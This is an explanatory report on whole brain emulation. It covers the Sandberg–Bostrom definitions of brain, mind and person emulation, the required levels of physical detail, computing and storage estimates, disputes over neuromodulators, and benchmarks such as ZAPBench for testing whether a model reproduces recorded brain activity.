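# Brain, Mind and Person Emulation: What Each Requires and What Each Shows About Self-Awareness

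## What brain, mind and person emulation mean

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain on a computer. Researchers would scan one particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model to simulate the brain's activity from moment to moment. This is popularly called "uploading". Nobody has done it with a human brain. Scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, according to the Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026), and a human emulation may come within the lifetime of people now alive.

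In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), described a computer model that is based on a map of the fly brain's wiring and steers a simulated body. He called the model "a real uploaded animal" and added that nobody knows what its experience is. He also wrote that a successful human upload "should feel like you."

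These three claims need different evidence. A model might reproduce the activity of a fly's brain without feeling anything, and even a model that felt something might not be a copy of any particular fly. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, which criticizes the announcement, calls a model without an individual's memories or connection strengths generic and says it is not an upload. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the model is not a full copy of a fly, and said he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

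Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) had named each claim eighteen years earlier in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the technology that came out of a two-day workshop held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007. They define a *brain emulator* as software, possibly with dedicated hardware, that models a brain's states and functional dynamics in fairly fine detail. A *mind emulation* is a brain emulator "detailed and correct enough to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind." A *person emulation* is a mind emulation of a particular mind.

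By definition, every person emulation is a mind emulation, and every mind emulation is a brain emulation. A chatbot that imitates a dead man from his letters is therefore not a person emulation, however good the imitation, because it does not model his brain. An AI system with a design quite different from a brain's would not be a mind emulation either, even if it turned out to be conscious.

The definitions guarantee nothing in the other direction. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, asks whether brain emulation would entail mind emulation and, separately, whether it would preserve personal identity. Researchers could emulate a brain without learning the answer to either question. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that one can emulate a brain from a database of its parts and the local rules by which they affect one another, with little understanding of the whole. They accept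 that researchers might know every component and interaction and still have no insight into how these produce consciousness.

The components are mostly nerve cells, or *neurons*. A neuron gathers signals through branching fibers, the dendrites, and sends its own signal down another fiber, the axon. That signal is a *spike*, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. At a *synapse*, the junction between two neurons, one cell passes its signal to the other, usually by releasing a chemical. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections. A *connectome* is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Some writers also use the word for a much coarser map of the connections between whole brain regions, and the roadmap's glossary allows both, so an announcement of a connectome could mean either. Both kinds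 of map are static and contain no spikes, so a modeler has to add the rules that make the cells fire.

### Simulation and emulation

Many people use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. The Allen Institute's page uses one in its headline and the other in the line beneath. Sandberg and Bostrom took "emulation" from computer science and distinguished it from "simulation". In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of description. The Carboncopies Foundation gives the example of an emulator for the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s. The emulator re-creates the old machine's instruction set and timing well enough to run the original programs unaltered, but it doesn't need to model the currents in the chips.

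As another example, Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, compare a weather forecast based on statistics from previous days with one based on a model of air currents. The two forecasts may agree about tomorrow, but the model of air currents should do better on weather unlike anything in the records, because it includes some of the causes of weather.

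In a footnote Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict version. Take a system S that is in some state x(t) at time t. An update rule f turns the present state and an input I into the next state, and an output rule g turns the state into whatever an observer can see:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A model T has its own states X(t), update rule F and output rule G. T *simulates* S if, given the same inputs and a matching start, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. The simulation is also an *emulation* if F = f up to a one-to-one relabeling h of T's states as S's. This means that h(F(I, X)) = f(I, h(X)), so updating T's state and then relabeling it gives the same result as relabeling it and then updating.

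(The footnote contains a mismatch. Its sentence sets the tolerance on outputs, but the inequality printed after it, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁, limits the distance between the states. Taken literally, the inequality would stop a model with a different kind of internal state from counting even as a simulation, and then the distinction would have little left to do. The sentence is the version to follow.)

A lamp with a push button shows the difference. The lamp contains a dial with positions 0, 1 and 2. Each press moves the dial forward by one, and from 2 it returns to 0. The lamp shines only when the dial is at 0. Suppose two programmers copy the lamp. Program A cycles through three states, red, green and blue, moving one state per press, and shines on red. Program B counts presses and shines whenever the total is a multiple of 3.

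| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dial | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Program A | red | green | blue | red | green | blue | red |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Light (all three) | on | off | off | on | off | off | on |

No sequence of presses can distinguish the three. If red is renamed 0, green 1 and blue 2, program A's update rule is the same as the dial's, so A is an emulation. No renaming can make B's update rule match the dial's, because the dial returns to the same position every third press, while B's total never returns to an earlier value. B shows the right light because its output rule uses division to reproduce the dial's cycle. Under the footnote, the likeness of the outputs must not be due to the form of G, so B is only a simulation.

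If someone opens the case and moves the dial to any other position, the light will come on at different presses from then on, but adding 3 to B's total never changes anything visible.

This is easy to forget. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, cites the roadmap's distinction but then describes the brain and its emulation as black boxes of which only the inputs and outputs matter. By that standard, program B is as good as program A. The roadmap's opening description makes this mistake a little easier, because it requires a model to *behave* in essentially the same way as the original brain. In a later description, quoted in Cision's *Can software suffer?*, Sandberg instead requires essentially the same internal causal structure.

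Under the strict definition, a brain is probably impossible to simulate, let alone emulate. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three neurons can behave chaotically, which means that tiny differences in their starting state grow until the outputs are unrelated. They propose a softer standard, on which the model's error has to stay below the brain's own noise. Such a model would follow a course that the original might have taken. An emulation could therefore meet this standard even if it and the original brain had the same morning and did different things in the afternoon.

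*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still uses this distinction and applies it to a language model trained on somebody's diary. When asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, such a model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory from the stored trace or report that there was none. The report also separates whether a model is an emulation from whether it is an accurate one, two questions that announcements tend to merge. A model can have the right sort of internal machinery and still get much of the detail wrong.

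### What counts as success

A model's level of detail is how finely it represents the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, from whole-brain modules down to quantum interactions. They separately list nine success criteria for what the model has to achieve.

| Criterion | The roadmap's name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
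| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list joined, so that each scanned object has its counterpart in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or waking |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behavior and learning typical of the species |
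| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most memories and skills kept |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation, or "person emulation" | Filling some social role, such as a human job, and being accepted in it |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective mental states of the kind the particular brain would have produced |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original mind, as the same person or as a surviving continuer |

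A team that has met criteria 1a, 1b and 2 has data but not yet an emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom note. Criteria 3 to 5 concern brain emulation, and a laboratory could in principle check them by measuring activity and behavior.

The roadmap uses "person emulation" in two senses. In the running text, it means a mind emulation of one particular mind. In the table, entry 6a uses it for a system that can do a job or, in the limiting case, pass for a known individual among people who know that individual. A company could meet 6a with a model that handles insurance claims and cite the roadmap when announcing a "person emulation", without having shown anything about experience or about any particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom think that everything up to 6a can do without strong metaphysical assumptions, while 6b assumes *multiple realizability*, the thesis that physically different systems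 can have the same mental state. From here on, this report uses "person emulation" only for a mind emulation of a particular mind, and calls a system that meets 6a a *role-fit emulation*.

Criterion 6b does not quite match its definition either. The definition requires the effects of *a* mind, while the criterion requires the kind of states that the particular brain being emulated would have had, which brings it closer to person emulation. A model that had the experiences of some generic human would be a mind emulation by the definition but a doubtful case by the table. A person emulation, as defined here, has to meet something like 5 and 6b together. It need not meet 6c, since someone could accept that a model is a perfect copy of Ana's mind and still deny that it is Ana.

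Sandberg and Bostrom call the three parts of level 6 poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. They say it is not obvious how 6a, 6b and 6c relate to one another, or how far meeting criteria 4 and 5 would also meet them. The mental *supervenes* on the physical if two things alike in every physical respect must be alike in every mental respect. If this holds, they say, a functional brain emulation at a fine enough resolution would meet some or all of the other criteria, and an exact material copy of the brain would seem to meet all of them except perhaps 6c. This does not imply that a model built from a connectome would meet them. Sandberg and Bostrom decline to examine level 6 further and give the rest of the roadmap mainly to criteria 1 to 5.

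Zanichelli and colleagues also exclude consciousness and the preservation of personality, along with ethics, in their preface. Both documents are therefore good authorities on whether somebody has emulated a brain, but not on whether the result has a mind or is a person. Asimov Press' essay *Building Brains on a Computer* still lists the relationship between the firing of neurons, personality and consciousness among the things nobody yet understands, although its author became more optimistic about the engineering after spending a year on a 175-page report about emulation.

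### Experience or its outward signs

*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a headache. Philosophers call the felt qualities of such states *qualia*.

The definition of mind emulation depends on the phrase "phenomenological effects", which has two possible meanings. The effects may be the experiences themselves, which the running model produces. They may instead be what experience causes in a creature that has it, such as wincing, complaining of a headache or describing the color of the sky. An emulation could show all of these outward signs, and it would still be an open question whether it felt a headache when it complained of one.

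Sandberg and Bostrom had the stronger reading in mind, since their criterion 6b names qualia and requires that the emulation be truly conscious. Mandelbaum also takes the phrase to cover experience, along with personality, character and intelligence. "Mind emulation" below has this stronger meaning. Only the weaker kind can be tested from outside, so a company with good behavioral results may be tempted to claim that it has achieved the stronger kind.

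*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) distinguishes *duplication*, which would reproduce the brain's biological or microphysical organization, from *realization*, in which another physical system has the same consciousness-relevant organization in its own dynamics. It argues that realization matters for consciousness, that duplication is unnecessary, and that simulation alone is not enough. Other philosophers reject this thesis but can still use its terms. Because a brain emulation on a computer is not a duplicate, the dispute is over whether it is a realization.

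### Four senses of self-awareness

The term "self-awareness" is even less precise. Linssen and Koene group it with several other traits, expecting a running simulation of a brain to feel, think, be aware of itself, have an identity and act on its own account. They take the feasibility of emulation as an axiom and do not argue that an emulation would have these traits. The term has at least four meanings, and an emulation might be self-aware in one sense but not in another.

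*Having a model of oneself* is the least demanding. A robot arm that keeps track of its joints has a simple one, and few people would say the arm has an inner life.

*Introspective access* is a system's ability to detect its own internal states, so that its reports about them depend on what those states are. A woman who says she is unsure of an answer, and says it because she is unsure, has introspective access, unlike a recording of her saying so. Like a self-model, introspective access concerns how a system works inside. A brain emulation could have both, and it would still be an open question whether it experiences anything.

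*Experience of oneself* is phenomenal, meaning there is something it is like to feel one's own body or notice one's own thoughts. Only a mind emulation could have this experience.

*Knowing oneself as a particular person* means knowing, for instance, that one is Ana and that Ana's past is one's own. Even humans can experience themselves without this knowledge. A patient with severe amnesia, for example, may feel a pain as her own but be unable to give her name. A person emulation of Ana would remember her childhood and believe that it was Ana. If Ana did not survive the scan, that belief would be false, so the emulation would not know who it was.

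## How much physical detail an emulation needs

Each kind of emulation requires a model of the brain's parts, so a modeler has to decide how small those parts should be. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list John Fiala proposed at the 2007 workshop. From level 4 on, each level keeps what the previous one tracked and adds something smaller. The counts below are the roadmap's order-of-magnitude estimates for a human brain. A *compartment* is a piece of a neuron small enough for the model to treat its voltage as uniform.

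| Level | What the model tracks | How much there is to record | What the modeler has to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and its processing, as in classic AI | Perhaps 100 to 1,000 modules | How each mental faculty works |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions, wired in the way usual for the species | 10^5 regions, 10^7 connections | What each region computes |
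| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^8 groups, 10^13 connections | How a group responds to its average input |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | When each type of neuron fires and how synapses change |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages along each neuron | 10^15 compartments, 10 variables in each | The physics of the cell membrane |
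| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^16 compartments, 100 substances in each | The rates of chemical reactions |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^16 compartments, 1,000 substances in each | How cells make and use proteins |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger units | 10^20 variables | What the joined proteins do |
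| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell these units sit | 10^21 variables | How position affects reactions |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behavior of each molecule | 10^25 molecules | Molecular mechanics |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | About 10^26 atoms, or fewer if only some molecules matter | Quantum mechanics |

Near the top, a modeler needs a modest amount of very complicated information, such as what a brain region is for, while near the bottom she needs an enormous amount of simple information, such as where each molecule is. The computing power required also rises steeply toward the bottom. Levels 1 and 2 hardly count as brain emulation, since the definition requires fairly fine detail.

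The ladder is separate from the success criteria. A team could build a level 5 model with realistic ion channels throughout but connect the neurons at random, so that it matched no actual brain. Another team might achieve an individual brain emulation (criterion 5) with a level 4 model, if spikes and synapses turn out to be all that matters. If an announcement gives only the level, readers can't tell whether the model succeeded.

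### Scale separation

Whether a given level is enough depends on *scale separation*. A system has it when we can predict its large-scale behavior without modeling the smaller scales. The roadmap's examples include lasers and computers. In a laser, atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field to produce patterns of light called modes, and a physicist can accurately simulate how the modes grow and decay without following individual atoms. A computer's logic depends only on whether each signal counts as a 0 or a 1, so a programmer can emulate the machine bit by bit without modeling the currents in its circuits.

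Turbulent fluid lacks scale separation. Small swirls keep altering large ones, and Sandberg and Bostrom say that large-scale prediction is impossible without simulating the whole small scale. (That is too strong for averages, since engineers estimate the average drag on a ship well enough. It holds for the course of a particular swirl.)

The notation for update rules makes the condition more exact. Let x be the brain's full microscopic state and c(x) a coarser description of it, such as a list of the spikes and synaptic strengths. A model at the coarser level needs an update rule F of its own:

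c(x(t+1)) = F(I, c(x(t)))

Such a rule exists only if any two microscopic states with the same coarse description, given the same input, still have the same coarse description a moment later, to within the brain's own noise. Suppose two brains have the same wiring, synaptic strengths, spikes and input, but one contains more serotonin, and a second later they are firing differently. A rule based only on spikes and synapses would predict the same firing for both, so it would be wrong about at least one. The modeler can fix this by adding serotonin concentration to the coarse description. If she can then predict the description's future from the description itself, she doesn't need to track individual serotonin molecules.

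Every repair might instead expose another influence from a finer scale. A model at any coarse scale might then still match recordings, but it would omit part of what drives the brain, so it would be a simulation and could not become an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no suitable cut-off. Modeling every molecule (level 10) would be impractical, because they estimate that it would require 10^43 operations per second.

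Nobody has shown where the cut-off is, below which an emulation can leave out physical detail. Sandberg and Bostrom think it could be at the synapse, with a simple rule replacing the synapse's chemistry, or at the step from single molecules to concentrations. They think the minicolumn, a small column of neurons in the cortex, is a less likely cut-off. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, which is a reason to doubt cut-offs above the neuron but is little evidence about those below it. To find the cut-off, the roadmap proposes modelling the same small piece of tissue at several levels and seeing which models reproduce what matters.

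Modelers already use separations of this kind to shrink their networks. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reviews methods that replace a population of spiking neurons with a few averages, which is roughly a move from level 4 up to level 3. One method uses the fact that NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, open and close slowly compared with spikes. The modeler assumes that everything faster has already settled and tracks only the slow receptors. Another method uses two equations that reproduce a population's firing rate and average voltage exactly, but only if the population is infinitely large and its neurons are all of one idealized type and all connected to one another.

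Bossard and colleagues follow one chain of such reductions from receptors up to whole-brain activity. The effects of receptor timing can persist that far, so a modeler can change the receptors as an anesthetic would and see slow waves appear across the simulated brain. However, the chain assumes, among other things, that the neurons within a population are alike. That may be acceptable for anesthesia, but much less so for anything that depends on which particular neurons connect. The researchers also warn that agreement with large-scale recordings does not identify a unique molecular cause. A model could therefore match a person's brain recordings and still get the underlying mechanisms wrong.

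### The other working assumptions

Sandberg and Bostrom also assume *computability*, meaning that a computer could in principle calculate the brain's activity, or at least every part of it that affects function. They argue that a programmer can add bits to each number until the rounding error is smaller than the brain's own electrical noise, with each bit improving the signal-to-noise ratio by roughly 6 decibels. This is their reply to the common doubt that computers, which work in discrete steps, can reproduce the brain's smoothly varying quantities. They think an emulation is very unlikely to need quantum computation, because estimates suggest that quantum states in neurons break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons act.

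*Component tractability* means that researchers understand the smallest modeled parts well enough to simulate them. *Simulation tractability* means that people could build a computer able to run the resulting simulation. If the parts are too hard to understand, a modeler can sometimes model a lower level, where the parts are simpler, but a computer able to run the simulation is then harder to build.

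*Brain-centeredness* is the assumption that an emulation needs the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body. The spinal cord complicates this assumption because some learning takes place there. It has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as the brain, so including it would add almost nothing to the computation required. If a team used a generic cord instead, the emulation might spend months of its own time learning to move, as a patient does in rehabilitation. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that this would threaten anyone's identity, since people with spinal injuries remain who they were.

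### What the 2007 workshop thought

In an informal poll at the workshop, participants roughly agreed that whole brain emulation would need a model at levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9, but that later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers had learned what they could safely omit.

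For levels 4 to 6, the consensus was that a scanner would need a resolution of 5×5×50 nanometers. The thinnest axons, and the necks of the small spines on which many synapses sit, can be 50 nanometers across or less, and an image needs points about 5 nanometers apart to show them clearly. Resolution alone is not enough, because many synapses are "silent", lacking a type of receptor they need to pass on signals, and they look the same as working ones in electron microscope images.

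Fiala thought that capturing a particular brain would take at least level 4, and that including everything ion channels, internal chemical signals and proteins contribute to the brain's computing would probably take level 6 or finer. Others put the minimum for an individual at level 5.

All of this was opinion, so citing "levels 4 to 6" as a finding would be a mistake. The roadmap names thirteen participants besides its authors, and none of them had an emulation to test.

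### Computing and storage

Level 4 models often use the *leaky integrate-and-fire neuron*, a simple model neuron that sums its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Most of the cost comes from the synapses, and a few lines of arithmetic give the total for a human brain running in real time:

10^11 neurons × 10^4 synapses each = 10^15 synapses

10^15 synapses × 10^3 updates per second × 1 operation per update = 10^18 operations per second

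The roadmap gives the same total, but its table lists ten operations per update, which would give 10^19. The synapse count is also uncertain. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* gives more than 100 trillion (10^14) connections, which would lower the total to about 10^17.

These differences are small compared with the differences in computing between levels. Level 5 in the roadmap has 10^15 compartments, each needing 10^3 operations per step and 10^4 steps per second, for a total of 10^22 operations per second. Level 6 has 10^18 chemical quantities with the same requirements, for a total of 10^25. On the faster of the roadmap's two projections of computer prices, a million dollars would buy enough computing for level 4 in 2019, level 5 in 2033 and level 6 in 2044. On the slower projection, the dates are 2042, 2068 and 2087.

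More efficient models of single neurons might save some of this computation. The roadmap reproduces a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, in which a plain integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5 operations per millisecond of activity and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the ion channels, takes 1,200. Izhikevich's own model takes 13 and, by his count, reproduces slightly more of the firing patterns of real neurons than Hodgkin–Huxley does. In the terms used here, his model simulates the neuron rather than emulating it, because it reproduces the spikes without representing the channels. A network of such neurons could still emulate a brain at level 4.

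Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, using simple neurons with one to five compartments. The roadmap's level 4 figure, scaled down to the mouse's share of synapses, is ten times higher. In 2025, a single graphics processor was fast enough to run a model like Zanichelli's, but even those with the most memory held only 288 gigabytes. The emulation therefore has to be split among several chips that exchange spikes, and memory and the links between chips now limit it more than arithmetic speed does.

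Storing the scan is a much larger problem. The same report estimates that, at a resolution of 10 nanometers, images of a mouse brain would fill about 1 exabyte (10^18 bytes) and images of a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 × 10^21 bytes). The roadmap allows 8 bytes per connection for a level 4 model, or 8 × 10^15 bytes for a human brain. The raw images would thus take up about 300,000 times as much space as the model researchers extract from them, though recent compression methods have shrunk such data by a factor of up to 128.

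A neuron count is a poor measure of how close a model is to an emulation. In 2005 Izhikevich ran a model with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, taking 50 days to simulate one second of activity. To save memory, the program regenerated connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, according to Asimov Press. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of activity. Each neuron had around 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and the team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Neither model reproduced the wiring of an actual human brain, although both had about as many neurons as one.

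Models with more biological detail are far smaller. Bossard and colleagues cite a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex that takes about six days on clusters with 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity. The Allen Institute's example for the mouse, which has 70 million neurons, is a model of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex. The institute expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data center.

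### Which details matter is still disputed

Zanichelli and colleagues say that it is still unknown which biological details an emulation needs, and that only experiments can settle the question. They also rate models on several scales, including wiring, cell types, learning and chemical signaling. This is more informative than a single overall rating, because a model may have excellent wiring but no chemical signaling.

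*Neuromodulators* are chemicals, such as serotonin and dopamine, that change how neurons respond to one another. The case for including them is the strongest. Sandberg and Bostrom call modeling all of them "probably crucial" because they affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness. More than 200 were known in 2008, and the roadmap expected about 50 further transmitters. Adding one to a running model takes little computation, but measuring them is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues count working fluorescent sensors for only 12 to 15 neuromodulators and related signaling molecules, and report that models still largely leave neuromodulation out.

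*Glia* are the brain's non-neuronal cells. They can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and waves of calcium spread through networks of them. The roadmap rates the need to emulate them as "possible". If they process information in fine detail, an emulation would need at least ten times as much storage, but its computing needs would grow less because calcium signals take seconds.

Some neurons are also linked by *gap junctions*, channels that let electric current pass directly from cell to cell. The roadmap calls them relatively rare in mammals, though they occur in the retina and a few other places. Anatomists recognize a gap junction by two parallel membranes only 2 nanometers apart, less than the 5-nanometer spacing that the workshop thought sufficient. Gap junctions can also make a simulation much slower, because the two cells influence each other continuously, not only when one fires.

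Dendrites, the branches of a neuron, matter to the choice between levels 4 and 5. Signals can combine within them in complicated ways, so that parts of one cell act like small networks, and Sandberg and Bostrom think that a model of the neuron as a single point may be unable to capture this. Modelers can divide the branches into compartments, but Linssen and Koene report that the error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and that there is no established rule for when it has become too large. They make the same point about time steps and numerical precision. On their view, a brain has no natural level of description, and a team chooses how accurate to make its model.

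An emulation might need even finer detail if the states of proteins matter. Researchers have linked about 200 chemical species to changes in synaptic strength. Many of these may do the same few basic jobs, in which case a handful of variables per synapse would be enough. But if the many possible states of each protein matter separately, the number of combinations could become so large that a model would have to follow individual molecules. The detail needed may also depend on how long the emulation has to run. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a model that only has to be faithful for a few days could probably ignore the growth of new neurons, but that one whose synapses never changed would be a severely confused mind, unable to form lasting memories.

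Linssen and Koene add that small omissions can accumulate. Studies of over 200,000 people have found hundreds of genetic variants associated with intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect. By analogy, a modeler who omits a hundred mechanisms because each seems negligible may lose something substantial. The analogy is imperfect because some of those variants may act by shaping the brain as it grows, and a scan of the adult brain would capture the result.

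In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum doubts the whole project because of the brain's chemistry. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, every neuron and synapse is subject to neuromodulation. Neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. Drugs can bring on sleep or hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome. Mandelbaum concludes that a functionalist, who holds that mental states are fixed by their causal roles, may have to look for those roles below the level of the neuron, "perhaps far below". Emulation was attractive because it seemed to need only a wiring diagram. If it needs a molecule-for-molecule copy, he considers it unworkable even in the medium to long term.

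The economist Robin Hanson, who had attended the 2007 workshop, replied in a blog post, *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, that this is old news. He writes that in more than three decades of discussions, everyone had accepted that more detail means more work, and almost everyone had expected the wiring alone to be insufficient. In the comments, a former PhD student of Mandelbaum's accused Hanson of attacking a straw man. Hanson takes an emulation to behave like the original by definition, whereas Mandelbaum worries that a copy of the connectome alone would behave differently, perhaps sluggishly where the original was energetic.

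Hanson is right about the roadmap. It rated even undiscovered neuromodulators as very likely to be needed, and a bare connectome falls short of level 4 because it contains no rules for firing. Mandelbaum's evidence is good evidence that the wiring diagram isn't enough, but it doesn't show that an emulation must copy the brain molecule for molecule. A drug that raises the amount of serotonin in the brain shows that the amount matters, and a model can hold an amount as a single number per compartment. The roadmap puts modulation at level 5 and chemical concentrations at level 6. By its estimates, these levels need ten thousand to ten million times more computing power than level 4. That is a serious setback, but even the higher figure is 10^18 times less than following every molecule would require.

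### Whether the three kinds of emulation need different levels

According to Carboncopies, the resolution and chemical labeling a scan needs depend on what the emulation is for. A brain emulation that only has to sleep, wake and learn as its species typically does could rely heavily on average values. A person emulation needs at least as much detail, and may need more.

Part of what a person emulation needs is data from the individual, at the same level of detail. Two level 5 models can have identical equations, one with ion channels set to typical human values and the other with values measured in Ana's brain. Only the second could be an emulation of Ana. Sandberg and Bostrom note that departures from the brain's standard wiring patterns may be especially important for a person emulation, and averaging removes them. Level 3 population models look unpromising for the same reason, which supports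 Fiala's minimum of level 4 for an individual.

For mind emulation, the level of detail needed also depends on which theory of consciousness is true. If experience depends only on the signals neurons send one another, a model that reproduces those signals is detailed enough. If experience depends on finer physical detail than behavior does, a level 4 model could pass every behavioral test and still not be a mind emulation. The experiments that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend would not reveal this failure, because they compare models with recorded activity and behavior.

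## How to test whether a model is a brain emulation

Recordings and behavior can show whether a model reproduces a brain. Before looking at either, a judge can check the model's description for the parts an emulation needs. This check takes almost no effort, and many announced emulations will fail it.

### Whether the model has the right parts

Zanichelli and colleagues use the term *minimal brain emulation* for the least that qualifies as a brain emulation. They rate models on seven dimensions in a table and define the minimum as a set of entries in that table. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues describe the minimum in words in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website edition of the same work. Schons, who leads the project, sets a stricter standard in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, which lists what a "biologically faithful" emulation would need.

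| Dimension | Typical of a pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation (website edition) | Schons's faithful emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial connections | Accurate connectome, down to the synapses | Verified wiring diagram of all neurons |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Approximately all | All, with a virtual body |
| Cell types | One | A diversity of types | Diverse types, including non-neural cells |
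| Plasticity | Fixed connections | Not on the list | Connections grow and disappear |
| Neuron model | Units without spikes | Point neurons or better | Neurons with many compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | Not on the list | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | None, or very coarse | The timescale of spikes | Milliseconds or finer |

By the website's list, a model could qualify as a brain emulation even if it had no serotonin and its synapses never changed. It might still be a very poor emulation, since accuracy is a separate matter. The Fudan model of 86 billion neurons doesn't qualify, because its makers guessed the wiring.

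Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the target brain's neurons. The website edition raises this to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and the fly model behind Eon's announcement has about 127,000 by Schons's count, or 91%, so it meets the first neuron threshold but not the second. A threshold on neurons alone lets a modeler leave out an entire region if it has few enough neurons. The volume requirement makes this harder.

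A connectome described as accurate also needs checking. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that, in the fly's compass circuit, differences between reconstructions can be about as large as differences between individuals and can make trained models fail.

### Predicting recorded activity

If a model has the right parts, the next test is whether it predicts recordings that its makers did not use to build it. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for this. The researchers held a six-day-old zebrafish larva's head still and showed it nine kinds of visual scene over two hours. Its tail could still move, and electrical signals from the tail controlled the speed of the scene, so the fish could "swim" through it. The fish's neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which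 happens when a neuron fires. A microscope imaged the whole brain 7,879 times, once every 0.914 seconds, and software extracted the brightness of each of 71,721 cells over time.

A competing model receives either 4 frames of activity (under four seconds) or 256 frames (nearly four minutes) and must predict the next 32 frames, about half a minute. For eight of the scenes, modelers may use 70% of the data for training and 10% to choose between versions, and the remaining 20% is for the test. The ninth scene appears only in the test. The score is the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded brightness, so a lower score is better.

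The benchmark includes two trivial predictors. One predicts that each cell will stay at its recent average, and the other replays the cell's average response to the same moment in the scene. Most trained models beat both, but not in every condition. Only 53 of 120 runs beat the replay when predicting 32 frames ahead from the short context.

The best of the original models on short contexts was a U-Net, a neural network that works directly on the video. Google researchers have since given the task to an automated system, which they describe in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025). A language model repeatedly rewrites code to improve its score, and a search algorithm selects which versions to develop further. The researchers rate the software the system wrote for predicting zebrafish activity as expert-level.

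ZAPBench scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows how low the error could go. They are also weak evidence about mechanism. With the long context, a model called Time-Mix did about as well as the U-Net, although it predicts each cell only from that cell's own past. A model can therefore reach the top group on this benchmark with no wiring between cells. The benchmark also can't check the timing of single spikes, because its data has only one frame every 0.9 seconds.

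A model can predict neural activity accurately and still get the mechanism wrong. Researchers usually can't tell how wrong it is, because nobody knows the true mechanism of a living brain. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, therefore used a simulated zebrafish with a 36-unit visual circuit whose connections were all known. An automated search generated hundreds of candidate models of the circuit. On familiar stimuli, the best one had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods, but it did badly on a pattern of motion that was missing from its training data. It had largely missed the connections from an early stage of the circuit to a later one, and compensated with connections within the later stage that don't exist in the simulated circuit.

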